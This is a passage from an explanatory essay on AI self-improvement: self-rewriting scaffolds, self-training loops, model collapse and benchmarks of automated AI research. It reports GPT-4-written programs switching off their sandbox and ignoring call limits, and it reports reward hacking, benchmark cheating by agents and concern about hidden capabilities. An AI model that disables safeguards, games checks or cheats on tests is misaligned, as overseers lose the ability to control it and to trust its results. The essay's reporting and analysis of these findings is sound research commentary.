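*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

In other words, each improver receives its own code as the program to improve, and its output does the work in the next round.

The main practice task used strings of ten 0s and 1s. A hidden rule labels each string by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in certain fixed positions. A program sees many labelled strings, a few of them with wrong labels, and has to label new ones. With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though a single run could get worse from one round to the next.

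GPT-4 proposed some sensible changes. One rewritten improver kept the three best programs and switched between refining them and trying more exploratory changes, depending on which had been working better. Others used simulated annealing, a standard search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The methods were mostly old, but researchers published some uses of them in scaffolds only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

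The researchers then tested one of the better improvers on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five, so its advantage carried over to new tasks. The size of the gain varied widely. On a problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

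Weaker models could not do this. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%, and the average got worse with each round. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. With Mixtral, a model with openly available weights, performance also declined, though more slowly. Mistakes are harmful in a recursive loop because a damaged improver has to carry out the next round.

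Zelikman and colleagues call this "not full recursive self-improvement", mainly because GPT-4 itself stayed the same. They measured the improver's skill only indirectly, through its results on puzzles, and acknowledge that an improver that is better at puzzles need not be better at improving itself. They also did not believe that its scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

### Auto-GPT

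Auto-GPT gave GPT-4 much more freedom than STOP did but achieved less. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's description from the spring of 2023, describes a program that chains together GPT-4's "thoughts" to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". The user supplies a goal, GPT-4 proposes a step, the program carries it out (by searching the internet, for instance), and GPT-4 sees the result and proposes another. One suggested use was a "Chef-GPT" that would develop and run businesses to increase its net worth.

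Auto-GPT's creator, Toran Bruce Richards, had wanted an agent to email him the day's AI news. According to Fast Company, he found that language models struggled with long-term planning and couldn't refine their approach as they went, so he built Auto-GPT to overcome these limits. It did not overcome them. Fast Company reported that such agents got confused, and a reviewer for Tom's Hardware who tried Auto-GPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job".

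Errors compound over long chains of steps. If each step has a 95% chance of going right and nothing catches the errors, a 50-step plan has about an 8% chance of succeeding. Auto-GPT let GPT-4 act for longer without making it any better at noticing mistakes. It usually had no equivalent of a unit test to detect a failed step, and GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own reasoning.

### Self-modification and safeguards in 2023

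STOP appeared in the same month that Hinton said on CBS that AI systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. Of these experiments, STOP came closest to what he described.

In one test, the researchers added a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, and a setting in the program that switched it on. GPT-4 then wrote 10,000 improvers, 42 of which contained code that appeared to run outside the sandbox. For GPT-3.5, the figure was 12 out of 10,000. In a second version, the researchers put an instruction not to change the setting on the same line, but this made no significant difference for either model. One program switched the sandbox off anyway, with a comment giving efficiency as the reason.

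Unenforced limits on the number of calls to the language model also worked poorly. Most programs stayed within the limits at first, but the improver kept those that exceeded them because they scored better. In another case, a rewritten program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and so received an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

A program that relied on GPT-4 rewrote its own code, and GPT-4 occasionally proposed disabling the sandbox that served as a safeguard. But the code was a short piece of Python, and the researchers could find these proposals with a simple text search, so the behavior did not resemble an escape.

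The experiment supports a less dramatic version of Hinton's worry. Restrictions on calls disappeared because programs did better without them, which doesn't require the model to want freedom. The loop failed with GPT-3.5 but worked with GPT-4, which was a good reason to expect more from later models.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The best-known successor to STOP is the Darwin Gödel Machine, presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a system built on a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes by experiment instead.

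They began with one coding agent, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit programs. Keeping weaker agents matters, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents.

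After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The underlying language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stayed the same throughout.

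Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and its progress soon tapered off. This is better evidence of recursion than STOP provides, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well an agent does on coding tests and its potential for further self-improvement.

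Much of the gain came from catching up with human engineers. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On the full benchmark, the same model scored 52.8% with a minimal scaffold built by people and 63.7% with Anthropic's own, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). GPT-5.5 reached 82.6% with the minimal scaffold, so a better model with a simple scaffold scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with an agent that had been rewritten for two weeks.

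Results from 2026 are consistent with this. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a rewritten scaffold raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from 5% to 40% on bug-fixing tasks not used in the rewriting. But the experiment had only 60 tasks, and stronger models from the same family rewrote the scaffold. Changing a scaffold that is already good may do little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three existing scaffolds and found that for two of the three models tested, the choice hardly affected accuracy, although it could double the cost.

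Newer systems can also change more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on it by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which can then also improve its procedure for making improvements.

In July 2026 the start-up Weco published AIDE², a system that spent eight days rewriting the code of a research agent on its own. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the rewritten agent beat a scaffold that human experts had tuned for two years. *How AI Is Learning Step by Step to Improve Itself* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the system kept seven successive improvements, which also helped on unfamiliar tasks. But nobody had shown that the improved agent was better at producing the next improvement.

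The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making more, but that no study has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Most of this work still treats the model's weights as fixed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) explores editing them directly, but the usual way to change them is to retrain the model.

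## Whether models could improve by training on their own output

AlphaZero, which Hunt's 2023 Scientific American article used as its model of self-improvement, did change its own weights. It learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, with no human games to copy. By 2023 researchers had tried similar methods on language models. Some of these methods worked, though they depended on people much more than AlphaZero had.

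### How self-play works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's training. A neural network takes in a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start out random, so its first games are very poor.

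Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. It then chooses a move according to how often the search explored it, and does the same for the other side. When the game ends, the rules determine the score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**,

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term is the gap between the actual result *z* and the network's estimate *v*. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities **p** match those from the search, **π**. The next games use the new weights.

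This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose without it, and the network learns to imitate those moves. A better network then improves the search. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Self-play also provides an unlimited supply of new positions and an evenly matched opponent.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It finished training after nine hours and 44 million games, then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Hunt's "nine hours" is correct, but DeepMind used 5,000 processors to generate the games, which would have taken one such processor about five years.

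The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

To improve by training on its own output, a language model would need a supply of questions, a way to find better answers than its usual ones, and a way to judge the answers. It can often find better answers by trying many times. The questions and the judgments are harder to provide, since no set of rules determines whether an essay is good.

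### Answers chosen by vote

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (October 2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues, a team working mostly at Google, had a model with 540 billion weights answer each training question 32 times, showing its reasoning. They treated the most common answer as correct and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached it, without consulting the real answers.

One question was to calculate the cost of a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two of three sample solutions got $108, while the third left the appetiser out of the final bill and got $96. The vote therefore kept the two correct solutions.

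Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 56.5% to 73.5% when the model answered once, and from 74.4% to 82.1% when it answered 32 times and took a vote. The new single-answer score is close to the old voting score, so the model had largely learned to do in one attempt what it could already do in 32. But the voting score also rose, and the model improved on six sets of questions it had not trained on.

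Voting works when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model is right half the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer will almost always be the most common in 32 attempts. If it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, that mistake will usually win the vote, and training on the result will make the model more likely to repeat it.

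The model could also write its own questions when given ten real ones as examples. Training on these raised its single-answer score to only 66.2%, compared with 73.5% for training on the existing questions. The researchers had to increase the randomness of the trained model's output to get the best results from voting, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Voting would probably have helped less in a second round, since it is useful only if the attempts differ.

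### A model as the judge

That December, Anthropic used a model to judge whether replies were harmful, which has no exact score. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the chatbot to criticise and rewrite each reply using one of 16 written principles. They repeated this four times for each request and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies.

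The new model then wrote pairs of replies, and another model chose the less harmful one in each pair according to one of the principles. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness to train a reward model, which it used to train the chatbot further. AI supplied about 57% of the comparisons, including all those about harm.

People who compared the chatbots rated this one as less harmful than chatbots trained on human judgements about harm. However, Anthropic had told these raters to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that just avoided the subject. The people who made the older judgements had probably favoured evasive replies, so the chatbots trained on those judgements were at a disadvantage.

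With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative requests. It had learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of giving better answers. People had also written the principles, about a quarter of the provocative requests, and all of the requests used to judge helpfulness. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that AI supervision could make decisions harder to see.

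### Answers that pass a check

A year later, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested a stricter filter in *Beyond Human Data*. They had PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. A program kept the mathematics solutions with the correct final answer and the programs that passed a set of tests. The researchers used at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. They fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and had the improved model write the next batch.

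The largest model solved 41% of the mathematics test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped only a little. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Its scores on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that it was learning the peculiarities of those problems. Unlike AlphaZero, which got new positions in every game, PaLM 2 trained on the same 2,342 programming problems in every round.

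Training on the model's own solutions nonetheless worked better than training on human ones, even when both sets contained one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so problems. The researchers suggested that a model may learn more easily from text that resembles what it would have written.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that whether such loops improve a model depends largely on the "generation-verification gap", roughly how much the model gains by checking its answers compared with just producing them. One version of this gap grew with pretraining compute, so larger models may have more to gain from judging their own work.

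A small error rate in the judge matters most on hard problems. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, 90% of the accepted answers will be right. If only one in a hundred is right, about 8% of the accepted answers will be right, and the model will train mostly on mistakes. An exact check avoids this, so it is especially useful on problems the model rarely solves.

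### How repeated training loses rare things

Some researchers worried about models training on unchecked output. As models wrote more of the text on the internet, later models would train on it whether or not developers intended this. In May 2023 researchers, mostly at British universities, warned in the preprint *The Curse of Recursion* that models trained this way would lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?* compared this to training a music model on Mozart, then training the next model on the first one's less sparkling output, which it called "Salieri". The newsletter Import AI (2023) ran the headline "Synthetic data makes models stupid".

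Suppose a collection of 1,000 sentences includes one about a rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being about the disease. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the disease and can't write about it, and neither can any later model. The disease might instead appear two or three times, and on average it still appears once. But the number varies randomly from one model to the next, and once it reaches zero, as it eventually will, it stays there.

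Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. For something that appears λ times in the original data, the chance of having lost it after *k* rounds is about e^(−λ*g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and each later *g* is 1 − e^(−*g*) of the one before. The formula gives these results for a large collection:

| Appearances in the original data | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 3 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
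|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

The number of rounds before a model forgets something is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data. A model would keep common words for a very large number of rounds but might lose an unusual medical case within two.

Real models also make learning errors, which can add things that were never in the data. In the journal version of the preprint, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages from that text. They trained the next version on the continuations and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with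 tails of various colours.

The researchers had generated the text with a method that favours probable continuations, so some rare material would have disappeared even without repeated training. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

Later work supports this remedy. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that collapse is provably inevitable if generated data completely replace the old data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proposed adding generated data to the old data instead, and *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports that doing so greatly reduces the problem. In the example above, the sentence about the disease would stay in every training set, however many generated sentences were added. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026),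 developers can also use watermarks or detectors to find machine-written text and give it less weight.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of model collapse in the research and concluded that several of the best-known scenarios are "readily avoidable". *A Tale of Tails* (2024), however, cites an experiment in which an image generator collapsed after repeated retraining on its own pictures of faces, even when those pictures made up only 3% of the data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* still treats collapse as a bottleneck for recursive self-improvement.

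The danger is greatest for a developer who collects web pages without knowing whether people or models wrote them. A method like Singh and colleagues' discards wrong answers and restarts each round of training from the original model, so errors have less chance to build up. But checking answers for correctness does not preserve variety, since a model could lose all but one of its ways of solving a problem and still pass every test.

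### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much further an exact check could improve a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the company trained from a pretrained model without human examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code. It gave equal weight to correctness and to whether the reply followed the required format.

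Training then made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of the adjustment depended on

(answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and a right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one. If 4 of them are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes but not always solves, and harder ones as it improves.

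R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with voting. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. In 2023, telling a model to review its reasoning had usually not helped, but rewarding R1-Zero for correct results taught it to do so more effectively.

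The training improved only some abilities. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions, so DeepSeek used human-preference data and further training to make the finished model, R1. Software engineering improved less because the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it. Slow testing would be a much larger obstacle in AI research, where checking an idea might require training another model.

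### New abilities or old ones

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or draws out those it already has. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts before training and 50% afterwards, it may seem to have gained a new ability. But the original model would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so the training might only have made a rare success common.

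DeepSeek's explanation leans towards the view that training drew out abilities the model already had. The company writes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero therefore did not start from scratch.

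Singh and colleagues had tested a related question in 2023 by giving the original and trained models the same number of attempts at each problem. The trained model was more likely to solve a problem at least once at every number of attempts they tried, but its lead was typically largest with a single attempt. This fits a mixture of the two explanations, though more attempts might have changed the result.

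The distinction matters for forecasts, because a method that only draws out existing abilities should eventually run out of them. It matters less in practice. If a model used to need a million attempts to solve a problem and now needs two, people will experience that as a new ability. Training can also make individual steps reliable enough for the model to combine them into long solutions that it could never have completed before.

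### Answers that no program can check

DeepSeek had found that during long training, models learn to exploit neural networks used as judges, so it did not use one to judge R1-Zero's reasoning. For R1, it used reward models to judge helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 training steps. In the January 2026 revision of the paper, DeepSeek still described large-scale training on tasks without a reliable judge, such as writing, as an open challenge.

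*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a technical overview from March 2026, defines self-improvement to include systems that use separate critics, reward models or teacher models. Such judges make it possible to train on essays or advice, but the difficulty then lies in making the judge reliable. A model trained against a fixed judge will eventually learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly, as Anthropic's chatbot did with its reassuring phrases.

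### How far the loop ran without people in 2023

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps using only the rules of the game and the engineers' training program. In *Beyond Human Data*, language models trained on their own output for three rounds in mathematics, and people had supplied every problem and the means of checking the answers. Singh and colleagues listed the need for both as limitations, and hoped that language models would eventually take over the manual parts of the work.

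In 2023 a language model could therefore write much of its own training material and judge some of it without a person reading each answer. People still had to decide what it should learn, build the checks and notice when another round of training made it worse. The training made PaLM 2 better at mathematics and programming, but the researchers did not test whether it had also improved at designing the next training method.

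## Whether AI could do the work of AI research

An AI system that built its successors without human help would have to do the work of AI researchers, who write code, make algorithms run faster on the available chips, run experiments and choose which experiments to run. In 2023 AI could speed up some programming, and it had found better algorithms for a few precisely stated problems. It could also carry out simple experiments, mostly on familiar data. Hardly anyone had measured whether it could choose good experiments.

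### Writing code

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe what they believed to be the first controlled trial of an AI tool in professional programming. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines and whole functions as the programmer types. The rest could search the internet but not use Copilot. The researchers timed each programmer until the program passed all twelve tests, and paid more to those who finished faster.

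The programmers who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56%. With only 35 finishers in each group, the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The study did not measure the quality of the code. Web servers are also very common programs, so the task suited a model trained on public code.

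Even a 56% cut in programming time would have had a modest effect on AI research. If a researcher spent a third of the week programming, it would have shortened the week's work by about 19%.

METR reported the opposite result in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Participants in the Copilot trial had underestimated their gain, guessing 35%.

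The two results are compatible. A freelancer writing a small program from scratch has a lot to gain from AI suggestions, while someone who knows a large project well may spend more time correcting suggestions than they save. But METR's result soon went out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that a second trial with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up. The estimate was unreliable because many developers were by then unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, and they probably left out of the trial the tasks on which it helped most.

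METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI but varying the model. Participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

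### Why more code is not the same as more progress

Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold rise in the code its engineers merge almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason is that people do their most valuable work first. Suppose an engineer used to have time for one job a week and can now do eight, each worth half as much as the one before. The engineer now produces eight times as much code, but the total value is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which is just under twice the value of the first job alone.

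Some of the work AI now does is work that people would not have taken on. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour and should not be counted as four years of progress, because the company would not have spent that long on the problem.

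Employees' impressions of their productivity aren't a reliable substitute for counting code. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains. OpenAI likewise expected its overall progress to increase less than its counts of code and experiments, since research has many other bottlenecks.

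### Finding more efficient algorithms

A faster algorithm has a more direct effect than more code, because it lets a company do more with the same chips. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that treated the search for a better multiplication method as a single-player game. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, though it works only in a special arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. When DeepMind scored methods by their running time on particular chips, AlphaTensor found some that multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster than common methods.

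DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in June 2023, searched for faster ways to sort lists. Its routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. Engineers added them to a widely used C++ library. FunSearch, published that December, uses a language model to write short programs, scores them with an automatic test and puts the best ones back into the prompt. It resembles the Self-Taught Optimizer, except that it doesn't work on its own code. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, while the largest previously known set had 496.

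People chose all of these problems and wrote the scoring rules. Much of the researchers' skill went into finding important questions whose answers a computer could score exactly. A program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices cannot discover that matrix multiplication is worth speeding up.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved on FunSearch by using the company's Gemini models to edit much longer programs. It found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini by 1%. This was a loop of self-improvement, since a Gemini model had helped to speed up Gemini's training, but it was a weak one, because at 1% per generation it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

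Anthropic reports much larger gains on a similar kind of task. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training should not be expected to speed up as much. Google's engineers had presumably already worked hard on the code that AlphaEvolve improved by 23%. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 on identical starting code is good evidence that the models got much better at this kind of work within a year.

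### Running experiments

*MLAgentBench*, published by researchers at Stanford University in October 2023, was an early test of whether a model could run machine learning experiments. An agent received a dataset, a working but mediocre program and an instruction to improve the result. It could read and edit files, run the program and look at the outcome. It succeeded if it improved on the starting result by at least 10%.

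An agent based on GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90% of attempts on one well-known older dataset. Its success rate was as low as 10% on competitions that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, and zero on a new research challenge. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4's training data included many solutions to the older problem. New problems are a better test of whether an AI could do research, because researchers look for things that aren't already on the internet.

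PostTrainBench, a later benchmark, sets a task much closer to what AI companies do. An agent has ten hours on one powerful processor to train a small pretrained model to do well on a given test. In results published in early 2026, the best agent averaged about 23% across the tests, compared with about 51% for the versions fine-tuned by the models' makers. The makers had far more time and data, but their versions also had to do well on a wide range of tasks. On a test of one narrow skill, an agent beat the makers' version. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had fine-tuned.

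Agents learned sooner to repeat other people's experiments. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models completed about 20% of the tasks in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Figures from that November show that its performance was uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models). A laboratory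 can gain a great deal from such a system, but it still needs people for the tasks the system can't do.

### Working for longer without help

In 2023 outside testers were more interested in whether a model could act on its own than in whether it could do research. The Alignment Research Center found an early version of GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help, according to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model that March. In August the centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals, reported that agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could complete only the easiest of twelve tasks related to surviving and spreading on their own. The team warned that this did not rule out success by slightly better models or agents.

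ARC Evals later became METR. By the summer of 2025 such tests had become harder to interpret, because a capable model might hide what it can do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks to measure how long each task takes a human. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since a model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

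In 2025, METR first estimated the time horizons of models from 2023, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered those estimates. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that for the November version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The table shows these estimates with those for some later models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

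| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

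The longer horizons are much less certain, because METR had few long tasks and had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on these. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, 27 hours would be more than 460 times GPT-4's horizon, or almost nine doublings.

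Some of those doublings were easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the nine doublings since GPT-4 fall in this easier range.

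The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a model with a 27-hour horizon can do.

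It can't do everything a researcher does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with records of real work at two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

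This is a strong objection to reading "27 hours" as the length of task an agent can complete in a real job. It is weaker as evidence that progress has slowed, because as an agent improves, people give it messier work, which holds down its success rate. But a forecast of automated AI research should be based on real work, where the time horizons are far shorter.

Even METR's own measure has been difficult to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought that guess was much too cautious because of Opus 4.6. November's figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is quite close to the original guess.

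### Choosing what to try

All of these tests give the model a task. Researchers also have to decide which problems to work on and what to do next when an experiment fails. They call this ability research taste.

Anthropic tested the first of these decisions by finding 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

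Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20% throughout a session, a model would win more than half of the comparisons only if the researcher went wrong at over two thirds of the steps. The improvement from 51% to 64% is informative, but it amounts to about 17 moments and depends on one Claude model's judgement of others.

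*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste by results instead of using a judge. It used eight new AI research problems, each with an exact score. To separate taste from programming skill, the person or model being tested chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same Claude model always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

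Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much computation to reach the same score. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the standard. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

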